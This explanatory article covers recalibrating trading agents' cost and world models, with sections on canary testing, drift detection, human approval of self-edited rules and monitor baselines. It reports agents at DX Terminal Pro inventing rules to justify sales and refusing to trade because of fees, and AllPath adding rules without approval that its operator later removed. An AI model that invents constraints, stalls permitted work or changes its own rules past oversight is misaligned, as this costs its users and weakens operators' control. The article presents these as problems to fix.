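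Two studies of sales forecasting also found little benefit in frequent retraining. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that accuracy stayed stable when models were retrained much less often. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that periodic retraining can cut computing costs by up to 75%. That saving hardly matters for a trading-cost formula with a few parameters, which a computer can refit in seconds. The main drawback of retraining such a formula is the risk of trading on a worse model.

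### Testing a replacement before it trades

The operator can reduce that risk by having both models predict the cost of every order while the agent trades using only the old model. Both predictions are compared with the same fill, so much of the price noise cancels out. If the old model predicts 5 basis points, the new one predicts 12 and the true average cost is 12, a test on about 50 trades has an 80% chance of showing that the new model has smaller squared errors. If the new model predicts 6 and the true average is 6, the test needs about 2,500 trades, or more than 12 trading days, to have the same chance. The test should use only trades made after the refit, since the new model was fitted to earlier ones.

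This comparison covers only orders that the agent placed under the old model. The new model may lead the agent to place larger orders or trade different stocks, and nobody knows what those orders would have cost. The next step is what software companies call a canary test, in which the new model controls a small, randomly chosen fraction of orders and the old model stays ready to take over again.

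Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a system that retrains a model only if a detector has found drift, enough outcomes are available and the current model has become measurably less accurate. If there are signs of drift but the other evidence is missing, the system alerts a person. Every retrained model goes through two canary stages, and the system restores the old model if the new one does badly.

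Sadeghian and colleagues expected the system to match or beat simpler policies everywhere, but policies with frequent retraining did better when the penalty for retraining was low. At higher penalties, the system beat three simpler policies on four of 13 datasets, within a limited range. When retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, removing the canary test improved the result on 11 of the 13 datasets, presumably because the test mostly delayed useful updates.

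Those experiments weighted every wrong prediction equally. A trading agent with a bad model can lose much more on one large order than on a hundred small ones, so the canary test is probably more useful in trading than these results suggest. The delay also matters little if the agent trades hundreds of times a day.

### World models in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, a world model is usually a neural network that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action. If the predictions suddenly become inaccurate, the program has probably encountered something new.

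*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses these errors to determine when robots should start learning again. The system, based on the DreamerV3 algorithm, predicts the next 15 steps and later compares them with what happened. It records the average error for observations and for rewards. If either is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot resumes training on new data only, since older data may describe conditions that no longer exist. Training stops when the errors, the rewards and several internal measures have settled.

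In one experiment, a model car was trained for 10 million steps in a simulator and then moved to a real track. The prediction errors jumped, and the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about 10,000 further steps, or eight minutes, and its rewards returned to the simulated level after about 40,000. In a second experiment, a hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot was weakened. In nine runs, the robot walked steadily again after an average of four minutes, but in another run the measures never settled and the system ended the attempt.

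The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. Rewards fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error barely changed. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning rose sharply, but averaging it with the other errors hid the increase. This is another reason for a trading monitor to check delay, impact and unfilled shares separately.

Retraining while trading is riskier than retraining a model car in a laboratory. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that the car has to repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. A trading agent would lose money on each repetition, so it should retrain on stored data or with very small orders. Their experiments also tested only sudden changes.

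*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) avoids hand-set thresholds by comparing two predictions from the same model, one of which uses only the model's initial memory. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) uses written rules as the world model. When an outcome breaks a rule, the program updates the rules and then practises in a simulation based on them.

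*ε-WM* (2026) corrects its predictions on a fast and a slow timescale, so that a passing disturbance does not spoil a good model. It had smaller errors than ten other models in all 250 comparisons. A trading agent could similarly use a fast correction for today's unusually wide spread and a much slower one for its impact formula. None of these experiments involved trading, where the noise is usually much larger relative to the changes an operator wants to detect.

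### Editing an agent's rules and notes

For an agent built on a language model, recalibration often means editing text, such as its notes, trading rules or prompt. The operator can't give a sentence a small weight such as 0.01, so a new rule like "avoid buying in the first half hour" takes full effect at once, even if it is based on one morning's losses.

AllPath, the paper-trading agent that reviews its own strategies each night, worked under two approval policies. From 11 to 27 August 2026, every change from the nightly review needed consent from the operator, Zhang, who approved four of six proposals and typically took 8.8 hours to decide. One approved change corrected an error in the strategy for Nvidia shares, which stated its target weight as a decimal (0.2) but its limits on further purchases as percentages (such as 12). The software read 12 as 1,200% of the portfolio, so the limits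 could never take effect.

The two rejected proposals would have added purchases close to the market price after the price had risen. Zhang thought semiconductor shares moved in cycles and the price would come back down. The agent had explained its reasons consistently, and the code could not determine which forecast was right.

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval. AllPath applied 56, each within about two minutes, and the code checks rejected none. The changes added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. The agent added the same exit rule for options to four strategies on 31 August, for example, and Zhang removed it from all four on 8 September.

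Removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, since an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons. The market also changed between the two periods, and the only operator is an author of the study. Still, human review evidently continued after the approval step was removed, with a delay of about a week. With real money, the agent would have traded on the unwanted rules during that delay.

The automatic policy had a drawdown breaker that, if tripped, would have required human approval again until someone reset it. The breaker never tripped, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Like other drawdown limits, it could miss a harmful rule in a rising market.

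*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents can revise outdated rules. Its benchmark has 1,800 sequences of trading tasks based on real and generated market data. In a third of them, the agent completes three tasks in which one relation holds, then two in which it has changed. None of the methods for updating notes or skills helped agents adapt to the change by a statistically significant amount. However, two contrary examples are weak evidence in a noisy market, so some reluctance to drop the old rule may be sensible.

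Lin and colleagues also tested stricter checks that an update had to pass before the agent saved it. The checks halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agent then missed better updates 16.5% of the time. The checks' decisions matched results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, almost the same as without the added strictness, so they made the agent safer mainly by accepting fewer updates.

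### Prompt corrections at DX Terminal Pro

Barton and colleagues corrected the prompt for DX Terminal Pro, their 21-day event in which agents traded novelty tokens, before any users' money was at stake. They made 24 revisions in about three weeks. To compare versions, they replayed 3,000 stored situations with the same market data, portfolios and user settings, so that differences in the results came mainly from the prompt. The main corrections were:

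| Problem | Change to the prompt | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agents justified sales with rules they had invented | Describe past decisions as context rather than precedent, and forbid invented rules | Fell from 57% to 3% of sales |
| Agents did nothing because of the 2.3% trading fee | Mention the fee alongside typical daily price moves of 10–50% | Fell from 32.5% to under 10% of decisions not to trade |
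| Agents sold a token due for elimination, although holders would receive compensation | Explain the compensation before the fall in price | Share of capital invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |

The last correction is the clearest example of recalibrating a world model, because the agents had misunderstood what they would receive for holding the token. They had placed 4,938 orders to sell it in three hours. The new prompt explained the payment but did not tell them to hold the token.

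When Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned it rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, they suggested a minimum rate of inaction for each level of trading activity. Agents treated these rates as targets, and those on the most active setting traded less than those on the middle one. An operator should therefore repeat the full set of tests after every edit, including tests of behaviour the edit was not meant to change.

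Barton and colleagues then left the prompt unchanged for the whole event, which made the results easier to interpret because they all came from one version of the prompt. But the tests measured behaviour, not the accuracy of predictions, and investing more capital is an improvement only if the investments are good.

### Learning from faulty records

Suppose an agent buys shares at $50.00 but the log records the fill as $5.00. The apparent slippage is −9,000 basis points. Even with a weight of 0.01, the correction lowers the predicted cost by 90 basis points, from 5 to −85. The agent now predicts that execution itself will make money, so it will accept almost any trade.

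The model should learn only from fills that match the broker's records, and the operator should limit how much any single gap can change the model. If a correction to the log arrives later, the model will still contain the error, so the operator should restore the model from before the error and run the later trades through it again.

Sadeghian and colleagues point out that a monitor that tracks only errors may be unable to distinguish corrupted data from real drift. Their system also checks the inputs, which it can do before outcomes are known. If it finds corruption, it restores the previous model and blocks retraining until the inputs recover or a time limit expires. This design is sensible, but in their main test with corrupted data, it did worse than policies that simply retrained.

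### Learning from prices the agent moved

An agent can also mistake its own price impact for a successful forecast. In the earlier example, the agent predicts a rise of 30 basis points and buys 400,000 shares. The purchase alone raises the price by about 57 basis points. The forecast seems right even if the price would not otherwise have moved, so the agent becomes more confident and buys more next time.

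The apparent profit is not real. The agent paid an average of 38 basis points above the original price. If selling has the same impact as buying, it will receive only about 19 basis points above that price, a loss of about 19 basis points before the spread and fees.

Subtracting the predicted impact helps only if the impact formula is right. A better test is to not trade on a random sample of the agent's signals. If the price rises as much after those signals as after the traded ones, the forecast has value. With a daily volatility of 200 basis points, distinguishing an effect of 57 basis points from zero takes about 150 signals in each group. The operator gives up any profit on the untraded signals, so the test is cheapest when the agent is new and its orders are small.

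Other agents with the same model cause a similar problem that this test cannot remove. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. They did not communicate, but each purchase increased the volume and price momentum that the others saw. If an agent learned from this episode that rising volume predicts higher prices, it would mostly be learning how agents with its own model trade.

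### Resetting the monitor's baseline

Recalibration returns the average gap to zero and restarts the monitor's record. If the agent recalibrates often, costs can rise indefinitely without an alarm. Suppose the agent corrects its cost model after every trade with a weight of 0.01, and costs rise by 2 basis points a day. Its predictions then lag actual costs by about 1 basis point. With noise of 10 basis points, the average standardised gap is 0.1, which is below a CUSUM allowance of 0.5, so the CUSUM does not rise on average. After 30 trading days, each purchase costs 60 basis points more, and the monitor still shows nothing unusual.

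Domberg and Schildbach's detector has a similar weakness, because it compares errors with their own recent average.

The monitor therefore needs to track a second gap, measured against a frozen copy of the last model a person approved. In the example, a CUSUM on that gap with a threshold of 9.9 would raise an alarm in about three days. The agent can keep trading on the updated model, which predicts more accurately. The operator can also limit the total correction the agent may make without approval, however small each step is.

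Approving a new reference model resets this second gap too, so the operator should first compare the new model with the original one from launch. The operator also needs a fixed limit on costs, based on what the strategy can afford. If trades earn 30 basis points before costs, a model that correctly predicts a cost of 65 shows no gap, but the agent should have stopped trading long before costs rose that high.
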